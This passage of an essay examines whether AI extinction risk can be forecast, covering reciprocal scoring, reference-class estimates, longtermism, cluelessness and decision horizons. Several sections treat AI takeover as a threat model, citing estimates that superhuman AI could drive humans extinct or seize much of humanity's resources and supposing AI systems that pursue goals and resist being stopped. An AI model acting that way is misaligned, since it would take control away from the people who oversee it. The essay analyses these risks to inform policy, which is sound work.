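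Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because that result would have had about a 5% chance if they were accurate. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call exaggerated tail risks "empirically undetectable". But a forecaster's record on 300 rare floods and coups might not carry over to AI, and there are not 300 events that resemble extinction by AI to test forecasts on.

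They also suspect that logarithmic scoring pushes estimates up. It gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of the plausible range. Their footnote gives a more accurate rule, which is to report the average. A forecaster who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible should report about 3.4%. That is 34 times the middle figure but not an exaggeration, because such events would happen 3.4% of the time if the forecaster's beliefs were right.

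### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, based on a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They suggested dividing good forecasters into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast came to the other group's median.

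In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each wins a prize if all three give the same answer, and they can't communicate. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will always do careful research, their best chance of matching that person is to do it too. If careful research leads everyone to 500 million, they will all give that answer.

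Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate by the main measure, and both beat the control group. By a second measure, which accounted for people's full range of estimates, those rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.

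This was an easier test than extinction forecasts pose. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who had a good reason to look for the truth because their prizes depended on what happened. Two groups predicting each other's views about 2100 don't have that reason.

In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. This agreement doesn't show that the rankings were accurate, and the forecasters greatly underestimated total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.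 The rankings could still be right, since someone can misjudge the size of a pandemic and correctly judge which policies help most, but nobody could check them directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring worked in these settings, but they doubt that it would work for extinction by AI. The method works only if careful research brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they think there is too little evidence to find. It also requires that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say, but participants in the next tournament can now start from this one's published medians of 3% or 0.38% and barely adjust them.

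Someone with unusual knowledge also has little reason to use it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each person has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. This works for articles but not for an original argument that the other team would reject.

Other tests of such methods give mixed results. Lehmann describes an experiment on a simpler scheme in which online workers soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee. However, Lehmann reports a 2025 study in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved their accuracy on low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* finds that a similar method works well for comparing AI forecasters, although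 it can confirm this only on questions whose outcomes are known.

### Reasons that the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government bans companies from releasing models for anyone to download, the people who would have used those models can demand a reason, and a 3% estimate from a forecaster with a good record is a weak one.

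Governments act on uncertain judgments about one-off events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of beliefs about whether Iran would comply with the 2015 nuclear agreement. Officials could at least explain those beliefs by citing inspections and Iran's past conduct. A minister worried about AI can also give reasons, such as test results or the lack of a reliable way to control advanced systems. The public can examine those reasons without accepting any particular probability.

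Leaving people free can also impose risks on others. Someone who thinks a downloadable AI model could help a terrorist make a virus cannot opt out of the model's release. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This view is common in liberal politics, but it is a judgment about freedom and cannot show which risk is larger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say it needs stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened.

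### What a number adds

Forecasters who defend extinction estimates reply that the alternative to a number is usually a vague word. In a 1951 report, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Narayanan and Kapoor face the same problem. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI while putting the chance of disaster at 15%, which they say is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. Their remark implies that an optimist would put the chance at roughly 0.015% or lower. That figure is more informative than their statement that policies should be helpful even if the risk is "negligible".

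Friedman and colleagues found evidence that precise probabilities contain useful information. When they rounded the probabilities in forecasts of world events into a few broad categories, the forecasts became less accurate. In comments quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But the researchers could check those forecasts, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.4% risk of extinction from a 3% one.

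Using numbers also makes contradictions easier to spot. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, but also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted attack on the US power grid and thinks such an attack would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The possibility of that attack alone implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if the sceptic had called extinction "extremely unlikely" and the attack "worrying". Removing it would make the sceptic's beliefs consistent, though not necessarily correct.

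Stated probabilities also let people see opinion change. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and about 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This is harder for extinction, since there is less news that both sides would interpret in the same way.

### From one in 10,000 to one in six

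In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested the claim that no past cases apply by collecting reference classes for the damage that superhuman AI might do if it existed. Combining them in different ways gave starting estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 that ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six.

Much of this range comes from the choice of which species to count, as the case of humans and other animals shows. About half of very large animal species died out after humans reached their territory. If humans are the only relevant case, superhuman AI would have a 50% chance of driving us extinct. But there are eight species of great ape today, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives about 6%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

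Past inventions raise a similar difficulty. Many have seemed threatening, and none has killed everyone. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for estimating the probability of something that has not happened in $n$ attempts:

$$\frac{0.5}{n + 1}$$

With seven broad categories of threatening invention, the result is about 6%. If someone splits the same history into 80 separate inventions, it is about 0.6%. The evidence hasn't changed, only the way of counting it. (The absence of past extinctions is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to record one.)

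The lowest estimates, averaging about 0.005% over fifty years, were for known threats such as asteroids and supernovae. But an asteroid does not pursue goals or respond to attempts to stop it, as an AI system might.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and acknowledges the complaint that people can play "reference-class tennis", each side answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some examples are better than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must favour to reach a high or low figure, which is useful in an argument. The exercise also supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because its highest starting estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest. But it weakens their comparison with an alien landing, since more capable species have wiped out others. It gives little support to certainty about extinction or survival, but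 it can't show whether the probability of extinction is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would control, with starting figures between 5% and 60%. If these figures are roughly right, a government concerned only with extinction could be ignoring a more likely problem, which is AI taking control of resources.

### Speculative and ordinary risks

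In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled out an impact after more observations. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals speculative. They say nuclear war is different because its risk comes mostly from events that nobody can foresee.

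AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that this distinction fails. The risk of nuclear war also depends on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader already plans to invade Taiwan, and skilled forecasters disagree about it too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

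The objection is right about the definition, since most risks involve both hidden facts and unforeseeable events, but it is weaker against the argument about evidence. The Metaculus estimates differ by a factor of 2.5, while estimates for extinction by AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case. Even a difference of degree can matter if a government wants better evidence before imposing more burdensome restrictions.

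The project's other example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" extended the rising curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that the world rarely changes so fast and doubted the worst scenarios, even if they could not say what would prevent those scenarios. The growthers were right, and governments that waited for proof lost time.

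This is a good argument against treating uncertainty as safety. It has limits as a guide to AI, because by that date the virus had reached more than 70 countries, the growthers could extrapolate from daily case counts, and earlier pandemics showed where the growth might lead. The AI Futures Project replies that many people at the time still called a pandemic speculative. But one successful warning can't show how often such warnings are right, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it chose one that came true over one that didn't, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

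The project also interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as telling policymakers to neglect speculative risks. This is not quite fair, because "AI as Normal Technology" calls for research to reduce uncertainty and for resilience against catastrophes.

### Confident claims of safety

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, nobody can know that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can estimate this risk, yet their essay also says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase it.

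Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes make other confident claims about the long run. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and that preparation for catastrophic risks is "on track". In their 2025 essay, they describe what they consider the median outcome without quantifying probabilities, but calling it the median implies that faster and slower change are about equally likely. Treating AI as a normal technology also means choosing a reference class that includes electricity and computers.

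Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they use these cases for qualitative insight, and that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to prove more. This is a reasonable defence of leaving AI developers alone until there is better evidence. But it doesn't make AI any safer, and an official who repeats that preparations are on track needs evidence for that claim too.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections also apply to forecasts a few years ahead. Nobody has a good reference class for how AI will affect office jobs by 2030, since no earlier technology could write a report and check a contract. But employment is not a rare event, and the figures will be available within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support forecasts of economic effects and AI milestones if the questions measure something important. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance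 of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little because the test was a set of graduate exams.

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project jointly forecast that AI would keep failing at routine real-world tasks, and remain unsuitable where reliability is essential, until at least 2029 unless strong AGI arrived first. They had no more of a reference class for this forecast than for one about extinction, but people can soon check whether it was wrong.

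### Policies that don't depend on the number

Suppose a government is considering two laws. One would ban training any model larger than today's, and the other would require AI companies to report serious accidents. The ban would be very costly, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the risk it prevents is 0.01% or 10%. Accident reports would be useful in either case and also help with fraud and faulty medical software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts strongly against basing the ban on a single estimate but hardly at all against the reporting law. They themselves say that governments should adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

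Long-run reasoning can support such policies without a precise probability. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, so they should start before the technology exists. This argument depends on how slowly institutions develop, for which there is plenty of historical evidence. But it also depends on there being a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, a phrase as vague as the "serious possibility" of 1951.

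A threshold is clearer and still avoids false precision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance that the next decade brings technology humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 20% can therefore agree on what to do. But people still have to judge whether the chance reaches 1%, and reference classes are too weak to show that someone who puts it at one in 10,000 is wrong.

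## When large distant stakes outweigh weak foresight

Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 may still have good reason to prevent it if enough people would suffer. Weak foresight might be worth using for the same reason. If an action has even a slight predictable effect on the distant future, and far more people will live then than now, that effect could be worth more than anything else the same money could buy.

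Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very long-run future. This is a much stronger claim than the long-run view. A minister can use a forecast for 2100 to decide how high to build a sea wall without thinking that the next million years matter more than the next ten.

The usual objection to longtermism is that the further ahead we look, the more predictability shrinks, and it shrinks faster than the stakes grow. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that nobody reasonable would "guide his choice by any forecast that went beyond a few centuries". Tarsney quotes Moore in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) and builds two models to find out when the objection succeeds.

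### How long an effect lasts

Both models concern actions that might move the world into a better state, which then lasts for some time. Suppose a treaty would save 1,000 lives a year, and a campaign raises the probability that countries will sign it by one in 1,000. The campaign would then save an expected one life a year for as long as it makes a difference.

It stops making a difference if the treaty collapses. It also stops if countries would by then have signed a similar treaty anyway, because the world is then the same as it would have been without the campaign. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events" and gives them a combined rate of $r$ a year. The chance that none has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. If the action raises the probability of the better state by $p$, and that state is worth $v$ a year, the total expected gain is:

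$$pv\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{pv}{r}$$

With $r$ at 1% a year, the campaign saves 100 lives in expectation, as if its effect lasted exactly 100 years. With $r$ at 0.1%, the effective horizon is 1,000 years and the campaign saves 1,000 lives. If the same money could save 500 lives today, the planner only needs to know whether $r$ is above or below 0.2%.

Forecasters can easily overlook what would have happened without the campaign. If the treaty has a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year, it should last about 200 years on average. But if countries without it would have a 2% chance of signing one each year, the two rates add up to an $r$ of 2.5%, and the campaign's effective horizon is only 40 years. Lock-in would reduce both rates, so it could make an effect last much longer.

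### A million dollars for health or for survival

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to give vitamin A supplements to children in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life by Tarsney's count. The other is to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example by funding research on new pathogens. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research that come more than 1,000 years from now.

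His estimate of $p$ is deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for that whole time. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so $p$ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

In the steady-state model, people never settle other stars, and humanity produces six billion years of healthy life annually until the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in 500 million years. Multiplying six billion by $p$ gives an expected gain of 0.00012 years of healthy life each year. To match the vitamin supplements, the effect would have to last about 83 million years, which requires $r$ to be below 0.000000012. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding. The yearly chance that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth and take our place could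 alone exceed that.

In the other model, people start settling other stars in 1,000 years, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of time. In this model, extinction research beats the supplements if $r$ is below 0.000135, or about one in 7,400 a year. That threshold is more than 11,000 times higher than in the first model.

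The table shows how much the research is worth if the supplements are worth 1.

| Yearly rate $r$ | Effective horizon ($1/r$) | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

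If people stay on Earth, cutting $r$ to a tenth makes the research ten times as valuable. If they spread into space, it can make the research 10,000 times as valuable, because the effect lasts longer and reaches many more people. The usual objection to longtermism is still partly right, since exponential decline eventually overtakes cubic growth, but a great deal of value can build up first. With $r$ at 0.001%, 99% of the gain arrives within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should probably think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

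It is hard to say whether the real rate is above or below the threshold. Tarsney thinks the threshold, 0.000135 a year, is at the high end of what is plausible for the far future. But the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving this century, which implies a risk of about 0.7% a year, some 50 times the threshold. Anyone who accepts Rees's figure for today has to expect the danger to fall a long way for the rate to drop below the threshold.

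The result is also sensitive to $p$. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. That makes $p$ one in 10 million for each $1 million, five million times Tarsney's figure. The research would then beat the supplements even if people stayed on Earth and $r$ were almost 6% a year. So Tarsney's steady-state result depends as much on how little he assumes $1 million can do as on how quickly effects fade, and nobody has good evidence for either number. Tarsney warns against taking estimates of $p$ too seriously.

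### How fast foresight fades

A constant rate of decline is convenient to assume, but the real rate might vary. In "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt ask the wider question of whether anyone can forecast the effects on which longtermism depends.

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard also tried to measure the decline using data from trials of anti-poverty programmes. An analyst might estimate that a programme will still be raising incomes in 500 years, but before seeing that estimate, most people would have expected an effect close to zero after so long. A sensible forecaster combines the estimate with that prior expectation, giving the estimate less weight the noisier it is. On Bernard's preferred, best-case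 figures, the expected effect is 10% of the original estimate after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years.

Both figures fit a simple rule for the weight that an estimate deserves $t$ years ahead:

$$\text{weight} \approx \frac{1}{1 + t/62}$$

This falls below one half after about 62 years, then declines much more slowly than an exponential. With $r$ at 1% a year, 0.4% of an effect's expected value is left after 561 years, and almost none after 6,168.

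The difference matters a lot when the stakes are growing. Between year 6,000 and year 60,000, this weight falls by a factor of about ten, while the number of stars within reach in Tarsney's model grows by a factor of 1,000. If foresight really declined in this way, growing stakes would increasingly outweigh weak foresight, but an exponential decline would eventually outpace the growth in stakes.

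No trial can show which curve is right over thousands of years. Rethink Priorities describes the estimates as highly uncertain and sensitive to the choice of model. The study recommends giving estimates of far-future benefits less weight in decisions because they are less certain than estimates of near-term benefits.

### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Being unsure about $r$ tends to strengthen the case for longtermism. Suppose $r$ is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The effective horizon is then either 100 or 1,000 years, with an average of 550. Using the average rate of 0.55% would give only 182 years, which understates the horizon because most of the expected value comes from the case where the effect lasts. Even a one-in-1,000 chance that $r$ is one in a million would add about 1,000 years to the average.

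Tarsney applies this reasoning to his models. He assigns a one-in-1,000 chance that people will settle the stars, and a further one-in-1,000 chance that their civilisation will be so stable that $r$ is at most one in a million. These chances are enough to make extinction research worth 47 times as much as the vitamin supplements.

However, the money must also make the difference between survival and extinction, and the probability of that is one in 50 trillion. Combining the three probabilities gives about one in 50 quintillion (a quintillion is a million trillion). A donor who follows this reasoning gives up the 333 lives that the supplements would save and almost certainly gets nothing in return. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what to do.

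A defender can reply that people are right to act on small probabilities. A driver who wears a seat belt for a ten-mile trip guards against a roughly one-in-ten-million chance of death, which is still about five trillion times the probability of the outcome the donor is relying on. Ignoring all small probabilities would also be a bad rule. If everyone ignored risks below one in a million, a company could expose each of the world's eight billion people to a one-in-two-million risk of death and kill about 4,000 of them.

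Another reply is that $p$ is tiny mainly because $1 million is tiny compared with everything humanity could spend. Under the same assumptions, all of humanity working together would have a 1% chance of making the difference. This is a good answer for a government or a large group of donors, but it gives no reason to think a stable interstellar civilisation is more likely.

How fanatical the argument is therefore depends on what someone already believes. If $p$ is one in 10 million and a large, stable civilisation is more likely than not, Tarsney estimates that a donor would have to ignore a probability of around one in 100 million to prefer the supplements, which is much closer to the probability in the seat belt example.

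Tarsney also considers a future in which people surround stars with computers that run vast numbers of happy simulated minds, and gives it at least a one-in-a-million chance if people settle the stars. One of the paper's reviewers thought the probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make the expected value negligible even with a payoff that large. Tarsney calls this estimate overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't clearly rule it out. He leans towards thinking that even people who dislike fanaticism should prioritize preventing extinction in cases like his, but he calls these cases borderline.

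### How many decisions the argument covers

Even if the argument works for extinction, it may apply to little else. Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that long-run effects settle far fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

Very large effects may become unlikely faster than they become large. Suppose a school reform has a one-in-ten chance of lasting 100 years, and each tenfold increase in duration is 100 times less likely. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is then one in 1,000, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is one in 100,000. These possibilities contribute 10 years, 1 year and 0.1 years to the reform's expected duration, so the distant future adds little. If each tenfold increase were only five times less likely, they would contribute 10, 20 and 40 years, and the distant future would account for most of the total. Few people could tell which pattern a particular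 school reform follows.

Thorstad also argues that possible good and bad effects may largely cancel out, and that people can't choose options they have never thought of. A town council may have some way to improve the next 10,000 years, but it can't choose that option if its agenda lists only a bus lane and a car park.

Longtermists can accept much of this. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments concern a few risks and a few choices. They don't establish the more ambitious view that long-run effects should settle nearly every decision. The minimal version would not change the town council's decisions, but it could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to look for large asteroids.

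It can also be hard to tell which effects will last. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden discuss this in a *Summary thread* about chapters from *Essays on Longtermism*. If a plague killed 10% of the world's population and the population later recovered, most future generations would be no smaller. Without a recovery, about 10% of all future lives could be lost too. In that case, preventing the plague would do as much for the future, per present life at stake, as preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden find that standard population models don't guarantee a recovery, so extinction may not be the only disaster with a lasting effect.

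### When nobody knows if the effect is good

The formula $pv/r$ assumes that the action makes the world better. Suppose instead that there is a probability $q$ that it brings a benefit of $v$ a year and a probability of $1-q$ that it does equal harm. The expected gain becomes:

$$(2q-1)\frac{pv}{r}$$

When $q$ is 51%, 2% of the original value remains, which can still be enormous, but the remainder falls to zero when $q$ is 50%, however large the stakes are.

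In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves separates harmless cases of this problem from serious ones. Helping someone across a road might delay a driver, changing who that driver meets and so who is born. One of those people could become a great doctor or a dictator, but there is no reason to expect one more than the other, so the possibilities cancel. In serious cases, there are specific reasons on both sides. The pathogen research in Tarsney's example could lead to a vaccine or teach somebody to make a worse virus. Nobody knows which is more likely, but that doesn't mean the two possibilities cancel.

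The same difficulty applies to faster technological progress. In the thread on *Essays on Longtermism*, Toby Ord explains that the value of bringing progress forward depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose every future invention arrives a year earlier. If an asteroid will wipe out humanity on a fixed date, people gain an extra year at the most advanced stage they reach. But if a weapon will wipe them out soon after they invent it, they die out a year earlier, with no gain to offset the loss.

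Andreas Mogensen develops the problem in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) by assuming the evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If $q$ could reasonably be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the expected gain is anywhere from minus 10% to plus 10% of $pv/r$. Raising the stakes increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain, so it doesn't help anyone decide.

Mogensen considers a rule that permits any option unless another one does better under every assignment of probabilities in the range. Under this rule, a donor who cares about the long run could reasonably give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that provides malaria nets. The nets save more lives now, but their effects on later generations are unclear. So cluelessness is also a problem for people who prefer near-term projects, unless they have a reason to ignore distant effects.

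It may be unclear whether even survival is good or bad. Tarsney accepts that a civilisation could last for millions of years while drifting between good and bad institutions, which might make preserving it worth almost nothing in expectation. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that people may be largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future will be good on balance. Animals are one reason for doubt. Tarsney's estimates leave them out, but Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in the same thread as Ord that animals already far outnumber humans and that many of their lives contain significant suffering.

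Tarsney replies that the expected value of survival would be near zero only if the good and bad possibilities balanced almost exactly, which would be an improbable coincidence. This reply is strong if people can put a single probability on each possibility, but it is much weaker against Mogensen, because a range of reasonable estimates can include zero without any coincidence. Waiting for more evidence will sometimes settle whether an effect is good, if the choice is still open by then.

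### A reliable sign and a lasting effect

Tarsney's argument requires good reason to think that an action will make things better rather than worse, and that the difference will last. It doesn't require a detailed picture of the future. He treats the far future as the period about which people can predict at most broad trends, not particular events.

To improve the far future, an action must have effects that are both lasting and good. Tarsney points out that anyone can make a difference that lasts a million years by burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, but that would help nobody. A new law against corruption would clearly be good, but a later parliament might repeal it, or might have passed the same law anyway. Tarsney therefore suspects that reducing the risk of extinction has more lasting effects than reforming institutions or changing people's values.

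A search for large asteroids comes close to meeting both conditions, at least for people who think human survival is good. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path, and human extinction would be permanent. The search might therefore be worth funding even if nobody can predict who will hold power in the year 3000.

For most other actions, it is very hard to find out how long the effect will last. The scored forecasts of politics and technology mostly stop at about 30 years. If $r$ is 0.1% a year, there is a 97% chance that nothing will undo an effect in 30 years, and if $r$ is 0.01%, the chance is 99.7%. We could hardly distinguish these rates with 30 years of records, yet in Tarsney's model of an expanding civilisation the lower rate makes the research almost 10,000 times as valuable. So evidence that an effect will last has to come mainly from knowing why it would be hard to undo.

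## How to choose a forecasting horizon for a decision

How far ahead it is worth forecasting depends on how much harm would come from waiting for better evidence. The last premise of the near-term view, that waiting does little harm, is true of some decisions, but for others waiting can be ruinous. A school that bans chatbots in September can lift the ban in January if it was a mistake. But a country that discovers in 2035 that it needs a nuclear power plant may have to do without one until the mid-2040s.

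### When more information stops mattering

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and stock, have a precise way of asking how much of the future a manager needs to know. Bardhan, Dawande and colleagues (2013), in *Forecast and rolling horizons under demand substitution and production changeovers*, point out that information about later periods usually has less influence on the best decision now. If the influence falls to zero at some point, that point is the decision's forecast horizon, and no information about what lies beyond it would change today's best choice. (This is not the same as the horizon of a forecast.)

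Suppose a factory pays $100 each time it sets up its machines to make chairs, and $1 a month to store each finished chair. It has orders for 40 chairs this month, 50 next month and 150 the month after. Storing 150 chairs for even one month costs more than a new set-up, so the factory should set up again in the third month whatever happens later. For the first two months, making all 90 chairs now costs $150, including storage, while two separate runs cost $200. The manager should therefore make 90 chairs now, and as long as costs stay the same, no news about later months could change that. For the third month, the manager only needs to be confident that orders will exceed 100.

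*Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* reports that forecast horizons in problems like this tend to be short, covering only a few orders, though in rare cases the method finds none. Most of the 200 or so papers listed in *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* are about inventories, production, capacity, machine replacement and warehouses. Nobody has cost figures for AI policy as good as the ones used in those problems, so nobody can calculate its forecast horizon. But a planner can use the idea as a rough test. If the most optimistic and most pessimistic reasonable views of 2060 lead to the same choice today, the planner can stop thinking about 2060 for that decision.

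Ministers who make AI companies wait 30 days between testing a model and releasing it can usually change that rule the next year, so they mainly need to forecast what AI will do over the next year or two. But lifting the rule is a more serious decision than imposing it, because a company might then publish a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

Forecasting mistakes are much harder to correct with power plants. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American demand for electricity was doubling every decade, and utilities ordered nuclear reactors as if this would continue. Growth slowed sharply, and the utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. A group of public utilities in Washington State finished only one of its five planned reactors, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

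Treaties take years to negotiate but can collapse quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Negotiators therefore have to consider whether a treaty will still be in force when countries need it.

### What waiting costs

A small calculation shows when waiting is a mistake. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of being real. Preparing for it costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. A government that waits will find out whether the hazard is real, and will then prepare only if it is. But a real hazard may strike before the government has prepared, with probability $q$. Acting now costs 1, and waiting has an expected cost of:

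$$0.1 \times \big(100q + 1 \times (1-q)\big) = 0.1 + 9.9q$$

Waiting is cheaper only if $q$ is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If a real hazard were equally likely to strike at any time in the next 30 years, it would be cheaper for the government to wait two years for the answer ($q$ = 6.7%) but not three (10%). So it can be worth preparing soon for a hazard that would, on average, be 15 years away.

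The example assumes that waiting settles the question, which is generous to the near-term view. Suppose instead that the government learns the truth with probability $s$. If it learns nothing, it still has to prepare, because a 10% chance of losing 100 is worse than paying 1, and it has run the risk for no benefit. Waiting then costs:

$$1 - 0.9s + 9.9q$$

This is less than 1 only if $q$ is below $s/11$. If the chance of learning the truth is 50% rather than 100%, the limit on $q$ falls from 9% to 4.5%. For extinction by AI, $s$ may be low, since the best signpost in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would have removed only about 5% of the disagreement.

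The example is also generous to preparation, which costs a hundredth of the loss and always works. Few real precautions are that good.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, laws and habits depend on it, so it is harder to change.

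One of Collingridge's examples is an early British royal commission on cars, which thought the most serious problem with them was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time exhaust fumes and traffic became obvious problems, millions of people lived in suburbs where they could hardly manage without a car.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He argued that officials should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and should look for signs that they were wrong. For AI, a government might start a register of large data centres while there are still few, because several kinds of later rules would depend on knowing where they are.

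The dilemma doesn't always apply, because control sometimes gets easier with time. Governments eventually cut exhaust fumes without getting rid of cars by requiring catalytic converters, which no official could have done in 1905.

### Better short-range or better long-range forecasts

Planners who worry about the distant future may still gain more from better forecasts of next year. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, built a mathematical model of when this is true.

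In each period, a decision-maker chooses the level of something, such as how many AI inspectors a government employs. The best level keeps changing, and the loss grows with the square of the gap between the chosen level and the best one. Changing the level also has a cost that grows with the square of the change, so hiring 100 inspectors at once costs ten times as much as hiring ten a year for ten years. Early warning reduces this cost by letting the decision-maker spread the change over more periods.

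The best new level is a weighted average of the existing level and the levels that the decision-maker expects to need later:

$$X_{\text{new}} = aX_{\text{old}} + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} b_t\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the expected best level $t$ periods from now, and the weight $b_t$ shrinks by a constant factor each period. For an adjustment cost that Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and a discount of 5% per period, the existing level gets 58% of the weight. The best level now gets 19%, the next period's best level gets 11%, and the best level ten periods ahead gets about 0.05%.

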